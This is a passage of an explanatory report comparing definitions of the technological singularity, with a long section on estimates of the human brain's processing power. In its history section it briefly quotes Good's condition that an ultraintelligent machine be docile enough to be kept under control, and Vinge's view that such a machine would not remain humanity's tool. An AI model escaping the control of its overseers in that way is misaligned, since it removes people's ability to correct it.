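# Defining the technological singularity: computers that match the brain's processing power, or AI that surpasses human intelligence

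## Where the idea of the singularity came from and the terms it needs

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history after which technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), changes human life faster or more deeply than people can follow or foresee. People have never agreed on what has to happen for the singularity to have arrived. This report calls the condition an author uses that author's threshold, and different thresholds give very different dates.

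Some people use "the singularity" to mean the point at which computers calculate as fast as a human brain. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) estimated this speed in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* In his summary for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he thought it more likely than not that a million billion operations per second would be enough. The fastest supercomputer in the June TOP500 ranking (2026) is about 2,200 times faster, so by this definition the singularity may have happened years ago.

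The inventor Ray Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045 in the questions and answers to *The Singularity Is Near*. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that it had arrived. Two news stories from 27 July about his remark explain the word differently. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes it to mean AI that surpasses humans, while ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) takes it to mean AI that can improve itself. Both ideas go back to the 1960s, and the word is a little older.

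### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

John von Neumann was a mathematician who founded game theory and helped to design early computers. After he died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalls a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could no longer go on in its familiar form.

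This is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Ulam doesn't put the remark in quotation marks, although he quotes von Neumann word for word in the sentence before, and he doesn't say who brought up the word. In a December 1957 letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) also described his first draft as "written in haste" to meet a deadline. Later authors turned the remark into a direct quotation, and *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) presents the words as von Neumann's own. If the idea was von Neumann's, he contributed the picture of accelerating progress leading to a point beyond which ordinary life cannot continue, but Ulam's sentence doesn't mention thinking machines.

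In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. A simple example is the function 1/x at x = 0. Its value is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001. It grows without limit as positive x shrinks towards zero, and it is undefined at zero. Astrophysicists later borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where the theory gives an infinite density.

The British statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism to the idea, machines that improve machines. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) grew out of talks he had given in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a footnote of his that appears in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual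 activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

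Good's definition requires a machine that beats everyone at everything, but his argument depends only on its skill at designing machines. A machine that was hopeless at poetry and diplomacy could start the same process if it designed machines better than engineers do. The two news stories of July 2026 differ in the same way, since one is roughly about Good's definition and the other is about his mechanism.

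The explosion also might not follow, though Good thought it "unquestionably" would, because each improvement could be harder to find than the one before. Suppose the first machine improves on human designers by 10 points on some scale, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and each later gain is half the one before. The improvements never stop, but their total never reaches 20. If each gain is instead at least as large as the last, the total grows without limit. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how hard AI research gets as it advances, and we can't determine that from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

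Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, which was wrong. His expectation that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" proved much more accurate. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he supposed that computers would pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but that the machine would probably still need to be "ultraparallel", doing a huge number of operations at once.

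Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. He had written about a "technological singularity" in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, but the text people cite is *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he first presented at a NASA symposium. He added the claim that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is the essence of the event. He thought von Neumann had only had normal progress in mind, and that Good had understood the runaway process but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

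Kurzweil added measurements of how fast computing was improving, plotted them, and used the curves to predict dates. He calls the arrival of human-level machines "just the precursor" to the singularity, a later stage at which technical change is too fast for any unenhanced human mind to follow.

So none of these four defined the singularity as equal processing power. Vinge and Kurzweil treat it as something that will probably have to come first. No one seems to have traced how the usage arose, but my guess is that people confuse the two because processing power, unlike intelligence, is easily expressed as a number.

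### Brains, computers and large numbers

A neuron is a nerve cell that takes in signals from other neurons and fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse, when enough signals arrive close together. The spike travels to the cell's synapses, the junctions where one neuron makes another more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and learning changes those strengths. Kurzweil estimates that a brain has about a hundred trillion connections. Each handles around 200 transactions a second by his figures, at least a million times slower than electronics, but the brain makes up for this by running them all at once.

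Engineers measure a computer's speed in operations per second. The older unit is MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Kurzweil recalls that an IBM 360 Model 91, the most powerful computer in New England in 1968, ran at one MIPS and cost a thousand dollars an hour to rent. The usual unit now is FLOP/s, floating point operations per second. A floating point operation is an arithmetic operation, such as addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part, as in 3.7 × 0.25. An instruction can be simpler, like copying a number from one place in memory to another, so no fixed rate converts MIPS into FLOP/s.

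This report uses powers of ten because the numbers are too long to write out. 10³ is a thousand, 10⁶ is a million, and 10¹⁵ is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, the million billion of Carlsmith's estimate. Dividing one power of ten by another means subtracting the exponents, so 10¹⁸ is 10³, or a thousand, times as large as 10¹⁵. Each factor of ten is also called an order of magnitude. The fastest machine in the June 2026 ranking, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflop/s, which is 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is 2,198 times Carlsmith's estimate and about 220 times Kurzweil's figure for the brain, 10¹⁶.

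Even a computer's speed depends on how one measures it. LineShine has a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflop/s, but it achieves about 80 per cent of that on the standard test program TOP500 uses to rank machines. A brain's processing power is far more uncertain because there is no standard test program or manufacturer's specification for it.

Vinge describes how widely estimates of the gap between computers and the brain varied at a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. A minority of participants thought the biggest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. The majority agreed with the roboticist Hans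 Moravec, who expected "hardware parity" in ten to forty years, meaning that a specified computer would perform as many useful operations per second as researchers estimate a human brain to need.

### Exponential growth

A disagreement by a factor of ten million sounds hopeless. It does less damage to a forecast than one might expect, because computing speed has grown exponentially. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, and exponential growth multiplies by the same amount. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. If it starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at

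N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

and the time it needs to grow by a factor R is T × log₂ R, where log₂ R is the number of doublings that make up R. Ten doublings give 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. A ten-billionfold increase takes about 33.

By the workshop's estimates, if computers double in speed every year, the optimists of 1992 should have expected them to match the brain in about 2002 and the pessimists in about 2025. If doubling takes two years, the dates become 2012 and 2058. The highest estimate of the brain's processing power is ten million times the lowest, which puts the two dates 23 years apart in the first case and 46 in the second. Adding one year to the doubling time moves the pessimists' date by more than three decades.

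Kurzweil uses a story about a lake to explain why people find exponential growth hard to judge. The lake's lily pads double every few days. When they cover less than one per cent of the water, the owner thinks it is safe to go on holiday, but he returns a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered. Pads that cover 1/128 of a lake, or about 0.8 per cent, need only seven doublings to cover all of it.

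An exponential curve has no fixed point where growth turns from slow to explosive. Kurzweil calls the place where this appears to happen the "knee of the curve", but it moves when the curve is redrawn over a longer or shorter period. Exponential growth also never reaches infinity, whereas a quantity that grows like 1/x, where x is the time remaining, grows beyond every limit as a definite date approaches. Mathematicians call that a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil grants that his own growth rates stay finite throughout and that the break in history will only appear to be one from a human point of view. Anyone who uses his curve to date the singularity therefore has to choose a level on it and justify that choice.

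### Hardware, software and training

Hardware is the physical machine, and software is the set of instructions it carries out. Speed is a property of the hardware, and speed alone does not make a machine intelligent. For example, the program that Kurzweil ran on the IBM machine in 1968 matched high-school students to colleges in ten seconds, a task that took people ten hours. It was also more accurate than they were, but it could do nothing else.

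Kurzweil treats hardware and software as separate requirements with separate dates. In 2005 he expected supercomputers powerful enough to imitate a brain by about 2010, but good software models of human intelligence only in the mid-2020s. Vinge thought that the software would take many false starts, and that machines would probably need hardware substantially more powerful than the brain before anyone got the software right. He allowed that a mind might run on weaker hardware and think very slowly, but he considered this far-fetched.

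Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs loosely modelled on neurons, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training a model means setting those numbers. The program repeatedly works through examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Once the model is trained, running it means applying the finished numbers to a new question.

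Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. A computer that sustains 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 10⁷ seconds (about 116 days) performs 10²⁵ operations. Estimates of the brain's processing power in FLOP/s are speeds, so they should be compared with the speed at which a machine runs a model, not with the total used to train it.

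### The two thresholds

The first of the two main thresholds, hardware parity, concerns a computer's speed. The second is the point at which an AI is more intelligent than people, and anyone who uses this threshold has to specify which people and at what work.

Either way, an author has to choose a threshold, then find a way to measure whether a machine has crossed it, and only then put a date on the crossing. Kurzweil's 2045 and the Collisons' 1 January 2026 are nineteen years apart, but they contradict each other only if both dates refer to the same threshold.

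## Choosing what counts as the singularity

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) predicted that machines would become more intelligent than people in 30 or 40 years, or between about 2046 and 2056. He also argued that the singularity might never happen. These claims are consistent because Walsh defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence without this runaway growth. Under Vinge's definition, which sets the threshold at greater-than-human intelligence, the same prediction would be a forecast of the singularity.

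### The candidate thresholds

Vinge did not much mind how greater-than-human intelligence came about. He listed four routes: a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, an interface so close that its user counts as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In one passage he calls superhumanity the essence of the singularity, and in another he says the same of the "intellectual runaway" that he expects to go with it. He thought one would bring the other so quickly that he had little reason to choose between them. Walsh, however, predicts superhuman intelligence without the runaway.

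"Greater than human" also leaves open how much greater, and at what. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) answered both questions in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* by defining a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". These fields include scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills, so a program that was superb at mathematics but poor at everything else wouldn't qualify. The definition doesn't depend on what the intellect is made of or whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they do things that no individual can, because Bostrom does not regard them as intellects and a single brain outperforms them in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

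For those who follow Good, the process of self-improvement matters more than the level of intelligence reached, but that process may not be a single event. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop alone is enough to accelerate progress in a software intelligence explosion. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs the chip technology loop, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first, where the delay is the time needed to train a new model, and chip production last, which requires building factories. Two people who both define the singularity as runaway self-improvement could therefore date it years apart.

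Kurzweil defines the singularity by changes in people as well as machines. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the definition from his 2005 book, a future period of technological change so rapid and so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". The book's subtitle, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, adds a merger with machines, after which people are mainly technological. Either could happen without the other. Technology might outpace people who never merge with it, or people might merge with machines over centuries, without technological change accelerating much.

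The hardware-parity definition has fewer defenders than its popularity would suggest. One of the clearer statements of it is in a paper about the search for extraterrestrial life. *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology* (Gale, Wandel and Hill, 2019) describes the singularity as a convergence of the capacities of brains and computers.

| Threshold | Who uses it | What an observer would have to see |
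|---|---|---|
| Hardware parity | Gale and colleagues, who credit it to Vinge | A named computer that performs as many useful operations per second as an agreed estimate for the brain |
| Greater-than-human intelligence | Vinge | A machine, network or enhanced person that outperforms the most capable people at stated kinds of work |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom, as a level of ability | A single intellect that beats the best people by a wide margin in practically every field |
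| Runaway self-improvement | Good; Walsh | AI systems that design better AI systems, with gains that do not shrink from one generation to the next |
| Change too fast to follow | Kurzweil | Capable people without enhancements who can no longer keep up, in most areas of life |
| Merger with machines | Kurzweil | People who do most of their thinking with non-biological parts |

### Hardware parity as a precondition

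Vinge's 1993 essay brings in the brain's processing power when it discusses timing, as a hurdle that computers will probably have to clear before the singularity. He doesn't use it to define the singularity, although Gale and colleagues cite the essay and write that he introduced the term "to describe the convergence of the capacities of the human brain and computers". His singularity doesn't strictly require computers to match the brain's processing power. Vinge notes that only the first three of his routes depend on better computers, so biologists could bring about the singularity by improving human brains while every computer was still slower than a brain.

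Speed and intelligence are easy to confuse because words like "capacity" and "ability" can refer to either. In their abstract, Gale and colleagues call the singularity the point at which the "ability" of computers overtakes that of the brain, which is close to Vinge's meaning, but a few pages later they write about calculating capacity. They also give good evidence against their own definition. By their figures, elephants have 207 billion neurons and humans have 86 billion, while a bee has about a million yet can navigate, build, forage and communicate with other bees. They conclude that programming seems to be no less important than brain capacity. If so, equal capacity is an odd threshold for the singularity. The definition matters little to their paper, though, because their argument about alien life only requires machines to replace biological thinkers at some point.

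Other authors use the comparison with the brain to make forecasts. Bostrom estimates the brain's processing power and when computers will match it, but he treats software as a separate requirement. For him, parity is the date by which hardware will no longer be an obstacle.

Transpolitica describes a version of the hardware argument that gives a date for the singularity itself. It compares the number of neurons in a brain with the number of transistors in a $1,000 computer, extrapolates the growth in transistors, and concludes that around 2045 such a computer will match all human brains put together. With about eight billion people alive, that takes roughly 33 more doublings than matching one brain. Nothing in the growth curve favours any particular number of brains, so anyone who dates the singularity from hardware has to choose a number and defend it on other grounds. Transpolitica considers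 the argument useful for getting the public's attention but flawed as a forecast, partly because breakthroughs in software don't follow a smooth curve.

A definition based on intelligence can also become one based on hardware parity when someone puts numbers into it. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, the economist Ihor Kendiukhov (2020) defines a "weak singularity" as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. In his worked example, however, he measures machine intelligence by processor performance, so the date he calculates is for hardware parity. He takes a median estimate of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the brain and 10¹⁷ for a leading supercomputer of the time, so the machine has to become 100 times faster. That takes about 6.6 doublings, or ten years if performance doubles every 18 months. Kendiukhov presents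 the numbers only as an illustration and says that the real ratio is extremely hard to measure.

### Attempts to sort the definitions

In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people were mashing three schools of thought into "Singularity paste". He gave each school a core claim and a stronger one:

- **Accelerating change**, which he associates with Kurzweil. Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more of it than our experience suggests. The strong claim is that it follows smooth curves, which let us predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.
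- **The event horizon**, which he associates with Vinge. Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the result will be far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because we would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.
- **The intelligence explosion**, Good's idea and Yudkowsky's own. Minds that are smarter than ours will use their intelligence to become smarter still. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

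Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might use Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to describe the computers of 2099 while expecting smarter-than-human AI well before then. If superhuman minds make the future unpredictable, that description is worthless. If those minds do research at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, progress will outpace Moore's law. The claim that the future becomes unpredictable also conflicts with the claim that AI will climb rapidly to superintelligence, since the second claim predicts what happens after AI surpasses humans.

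Extending a trend is a reasonable way to date a threshold that comes before AI starts to change the trend, such as computers matching the brain's processing power, but a poor way to date anything after that.

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. Four of them are accelerating change, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The others are technology that speeds up the development of better technology, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, and the point at which growth begins to slow. None of the nine is hardware parity with the brain. Sandberg adds that even Vinge's essay uses several of the meanings, and that some critics would rather drop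 the word. Bostrom more or less did so in the first chapter of his later book *Superintelligence*, where he sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people group under the singularity.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides the event into three levels of machine intelligence. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He uses "singularity" for an explosion of intelligence through Good's mechanism, and distinguishes this from a looser sense,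 in which rapid technological change has unpredictable consequences, and from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite.

The levels are useful because they compare machines with both the average person and the best. A machine that beats the average person but loses to the best has reached AI but not AI+, so one observer can correctly say that it has matched humans and another that it hasn't surpassed them. Chalmers also stipulates that a system doesn't become more intelligent merely by running faster, so moving the same program to a faster computer can't take it from AI to AI+.

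The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk and complained, in a piece that IEET published, that Chalmers "consistently refused to define" the three terms. The published paper does define them, but the definitions rely on a measure of intelligence that can rank a mouse, a person and a machine, and Chalmers assumes for the main argument that such a measure exists.

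Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume of essays by supporters and critics, instead looked for what the accounts have in common. They found two features: acceleration, meaning that some quantity grows ever faster, and discontinuity, meaning a turning point in human history. They used the two together to decide whether a manuscript was about the singularity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, added superintelligence as a third feature, which he says the earlier definition had taken for granted. He also insists on asking whether an author means a superintelligent machine or our own descendants with enhanced minds, and he thinks that mixing up the two has caused endless confusion.

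The three features describe most of the literature well, but they don't have to occur together. Sandberg describes a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year from a very low start. People are bad at noticing differences between machines that are all far less intelligent than they are, so little seems to happen for a long time, and then machines pass through the narrow human range and keep going. The model produces a discontinuity and eventually superintelligence without any acceleration. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to treat this step as more important than earlier leaps in complexity.

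### Tests of a usable threshold

Eden and colleagues asked their contributors what exactly they were claiming, whether evidence could refute it, and whether the singularity was a sudden transition or a gradual process. Yudkowsky also asked what made one proposed singularity an interesting point in history, apart from its definition. An old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, had defined it as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down.

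These questions suggest three tests. A threshold is observable if people who disagree about AI could still agree on whether something has crossed it. It is datable if the crossing is quick enough to assign to a particular year. It is consequential if something important happens at the threshold that wouldn't happen just short of it.

Hardware parity does well on the first two criteria. The brain's processing power is only an estimate, but once people agree on a figure, they can calculate which computers match it and check when those computers were switched on. The weakness of this definition is that crossing the threshold has no immediate effect. A computer at 99 per cent of the brain's estimated speed runs the same programs almost as fast as one at 101 per cent. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, supercomputers passed the threshold some time ago without any immediate change in people's lives.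 Parity is easy to measure because it concerns only one ingredient of intelligence, but for the same reason, reaching it has few consequences.

A superintelligent machine, one that beat the best scientists, strategists and negotiators by a wide margin, would obviously matter. An extreme case would be easy to recognize, but otherwise it is hard to tell when a machine has become superintelligent. Walsh asks whether a machine has to exceed average human intelligence or that of the smartest human ever, and deciding which work to test is at least as difficult. Machines also surpass people at different tasks at different times. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but AlphaGo did not beat Lee Sedol at the board game Go until 19 years later. Someone who waits for superiority in "practically every field" has to wait until machines excel in the last few fields, and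 has to decide how many exceptions "practically" allows.

Vinge's version has an extra problem because he also counts people who work closely with machines. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably already get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. If such a test were the measure, the singularity would already have happened. He obviously didn't think it had, so the answer depends heavily on the choice of test.

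Runaway self-improvement comes somewhere in between. Observers can record how much AI research AI does and how fast progress is, but whether it speeds up can depend on the scale they use. Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line if one measures intelligence logarithmically. The start of the process is also hard to date. According to a *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's critique of the singularity hypothesis, the hypothesis requires general intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate "for a sustained period". Observers could not tell such growth from a brief spurt until it had lasted a while, so they could only date its beginning in retrospect. The consequences depend on how far the process goes, since a feedback loop that stopped after two rounds would be real self-improvement but would change very little.

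Kurzweil's two thresholds would clearly matter, but he describes a period, not a moment. No specialist can read everything new in a large field even now, so "too fast to follow" needs to specify how far behind people must fall. A merger with machines would probably also be gradual. Vinge's examples of early steps include nerve-controlled artificial limbs and direct links into the brain, and it is hard to say which implant would mark the threshold.

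The horizon of prediction is worse in this respect, because prediction can be partial. I can predict that Deep Blue will beat me at chess even though I can't guess its next move.

Kendiukhov tries to avoid these difficulties with his "strong singularity", the point at which machine intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time. Infinity is above any threshold other people might choose, so he argues that if the strong singularity happens, every other singularity has happened too. This works for thresholds on the same scale, but not for a merger, because a machine's intelligence could grow without limit while people stayed as they are. Kendiukhov also accepts that physical limits would prevent any real machine from becoming infinitely intelligent, so no one could observe the crossing. He uses the infinity as a mathematical sign that some drastic change is coming, which is sensible but doesn't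 specify which change to look for.

### Whether the threshold has to be sharp

One reply is that it doesn't matter exactly where the line is. Historians can't name the day the Industrial Revolution began, but they can still show that it changed how people live. Chalmers makes a similar reply. If there is no sharp border between AI+ and other systems, he starts from any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator and asks whether it can create something more intelligent still. He also notes that the process could in principle begin well below the human level, with a system less intelligent than we are overall but good at improving itself. Walsh, who doubts the explosion, agrees that human intelligence is unlikely to be a special tipping point. He places it on a wide spectrum that runs from the cockroach through the mouse to us.

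Chalmers goes further and restates the argument without general intelligence. This version doesn't require anyone to decide whether a machine is "more intelligent than a human", but it makes three assumptions. First, some ability amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it is correspondingly better at creating systems with still more. Programming might be an example. Second, people can build a system that has more of this ability than they do. Third, some other ability that we care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, increases along with the first. If these assumptions hold and nothing interferes, both abilities will explode.

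This is a good answer to someone who thinks a vague threshold makes the idea meaningless, but it doesn't help someone who gives a date. If AI overtakes the average person in one year and the best person ten years later, "AI became more intelligent than people" has no single date, and an honest forecaster would give the whole decade or specify which person they mean. The Collisons named a single day, so they need a threshold precise enough to be crossed on a particular day.

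But Chalmers's restatement also suggests that a threshold would be easier to check if it replaced "intelligence" with a named ability and a named group of people. Observers could test whether "AI systems write better AI software than the best human programmers", and that ability is close to the one Good's mechanism needs. However, the consequences would no longer follow from the definition. Chalmers finds it more plausible that an explosion would also increase the capacity to do science than the capacity to be happy, and the link to each ability needs its own evidence.

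## Estimating the processing power of the human brain

Using hardware parity as a threshold requires an estimate of the brain's processing power. The estimates Carlsmith collected from other authors range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second, mainly because the authors disagree about how much of the brain's activity a computer would have to imitate. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods: counting the signals that pass between neurons, scaling up from parts of the brain whose work computers can already do, using the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, and looking briefly at how much information the brain moves around.

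### What the figures mean

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week. The computer doesn't have to work the way a brain does or be conscious, and it has to match only one ordinary brain, not a combination of the best performers in every field.

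How much computing power is enough to match the brain is a different question from how fast the brain "really" is, and he explains the difference with a bridge. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge but can only study a steel one. You might work out that 100,000 bricks are enough to do everything the steel does, but a cleverer design might need half as many. There is therefore no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. In the same way, if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, a computer with 10¹⁴ might still manage it with better software.

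Counting a machine's parts can also greatly overestimate its processing power. The V100, a chip Nvidia makes for AI, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per cycle, or 2 × 10¹⁹ a second. The chip delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times less, because a single multiplication uses thousands of transistors. Estimates based on counting synapses may be too high for the same reason, or too low if important computation happens inside the parts assumed to be simple.

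### Counting the signals between neurons

In 1998, Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying the number of neurons, the synapses per neuron, the signals that cross each synapse per second, and the bits in each signal.

10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He put this at 10¹⁷ operations per second, counting each bit as one operation. He thought the true value couldn't be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer may not need to imitate every neuron in a group.

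The hundred signals a second is the most doubtful of the four numbers. Some neurons can fire that fast, but recordings from living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 times a second, and even these may be too high because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. The brain's energy use also suggests a lower rate. A 2003 study by Peter Lennie, which Carlsmith relies on, put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes a second. Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Carlsmith therefore uses a range of 0.1 to 1. With those rates, Bostrom's product falls to between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

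Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ and most other published estimates come from the same kind of calculation, and differ mainly in the assumed number of synapses and firing rate. Their rough agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are correct, since a flawed approach would make them all wrong.

Carlsmith's own version starts with the number of spikes that arrive at synapses:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes a second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second

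When a spike arrives, it raises or lowers the voltage across the receiving neuron's membrane by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can imitate this with one addition, which takes one FLOP. Real synapses are more complicated. The effect of a spike builds up and fades over some 20 milliseconds, for example, and Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs for that alone. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike, to cover things he may have missed, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

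The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. This may take about as much computation as simulating the synapses, even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons. A synapse only needs updating when a spike arrives, once a second or less often, whereas a simulated neuron may need an update every thousandth of a second. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, so 10¹¹ neurons again need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

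Carlsmith considers the amount of computation needed for learning one of the largest uncertainties. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it might take three to five FLOPs per update. The usual method for training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Slower changes add little computation. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5 per cent of the tiny spines on which many synapses sit appeared or vanished over two weeks. He concludes that up to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike would probably cover learning too.

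This account leaves out other signals in the brain, such as chemicals that drift through whole regions and direct electrical contacts between cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons and also do some signalling. Carlsmith doubts that any of these would change the total much. Drifting chemicals are slow and reach many cells at once, so they carry fewer separate messages, and one estimate is that a glial cell uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. He is less sure about the electrical contacts, which are rare but might need constant updating.

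He didn't arrive at the identical ranges for synapses, firing and learning independently, so they don't confirm one another. He started from one FLOP per spike and checked whether one or two extra factors of ten would cover the complications. The total also depends heavily on his decision to count operations only when a spike arrives. If the computer had to update every synapse every millisecond, even one FLOP per update would require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

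### How much detail of a neuron matters

The pessimists at the 1992 workshop based their high estimate on the power of single neurons. Vinge thought that if they were right, there might never be a singularity, because hardware would stop improving while still far short of the brain. People wouldn't be able to automate the design work needed to improve it further.

In a 2008 study, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the FLOP/s needed to emulate a brain, or copy its workings in software, at different levels of detail. The table combines their estimates for some of these levels, as Carlsmith reports them, with his own figures for particular models of a neuron.

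| What the computer imitates | FLOP/s for a whole brain | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons as simple functions that add up their inputs, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ | Carlsmith |
| The activity of populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Spiking neurons with simplified equations (13 FLOPs per millisecond) | 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith |
| The electric currents through each neuron's membrane, with the neuron as a single compartment (120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond) | 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith |
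| A network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| The cell's metabolism | 10²⁵ | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | Sandberg and Bostrom |

The highest requirement in the table is 10³⁰ times the lowest, even though all of them are for emulating the same brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures are very rough. Carlsmith points out that their 10¹⁸ doesn't fit the method they use elsewhere, which would give 10¹⁹ (10¹⁵ synapses × 10 FLOPs per update × 1,000 updates a second). A 2007 workshop on brain emulation informally polled its participants, who were not a random sample of neuroscientists. Most thought the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism, two levels whose requirements differ by a factor of ten million.

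There is some evidence that simple models of neurons are good enough. When researchers injected random currents into cells in a dish, one model predicted about 82 per cent of the spikes of one type of brain cell and 60 per cent of those of another. But nobody knows how accurate the predictions have to be. A model could predict much of a neuron's activity and still miss the information it carries.

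Much of the argument concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Simple models treat them as wires that carry everything to the cell body, but real dendrites can combine signals on the way and even produce spikes of their own. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time, suggested a reason why this might add little. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow one FLOP for each addition and ten for the function that turns the sum into an output. That makes 1,010 FLOPs. Now divide the inputs among ten branches that each add up 100 signals and apply a function of their own, and let the cell body combine the results. The total is

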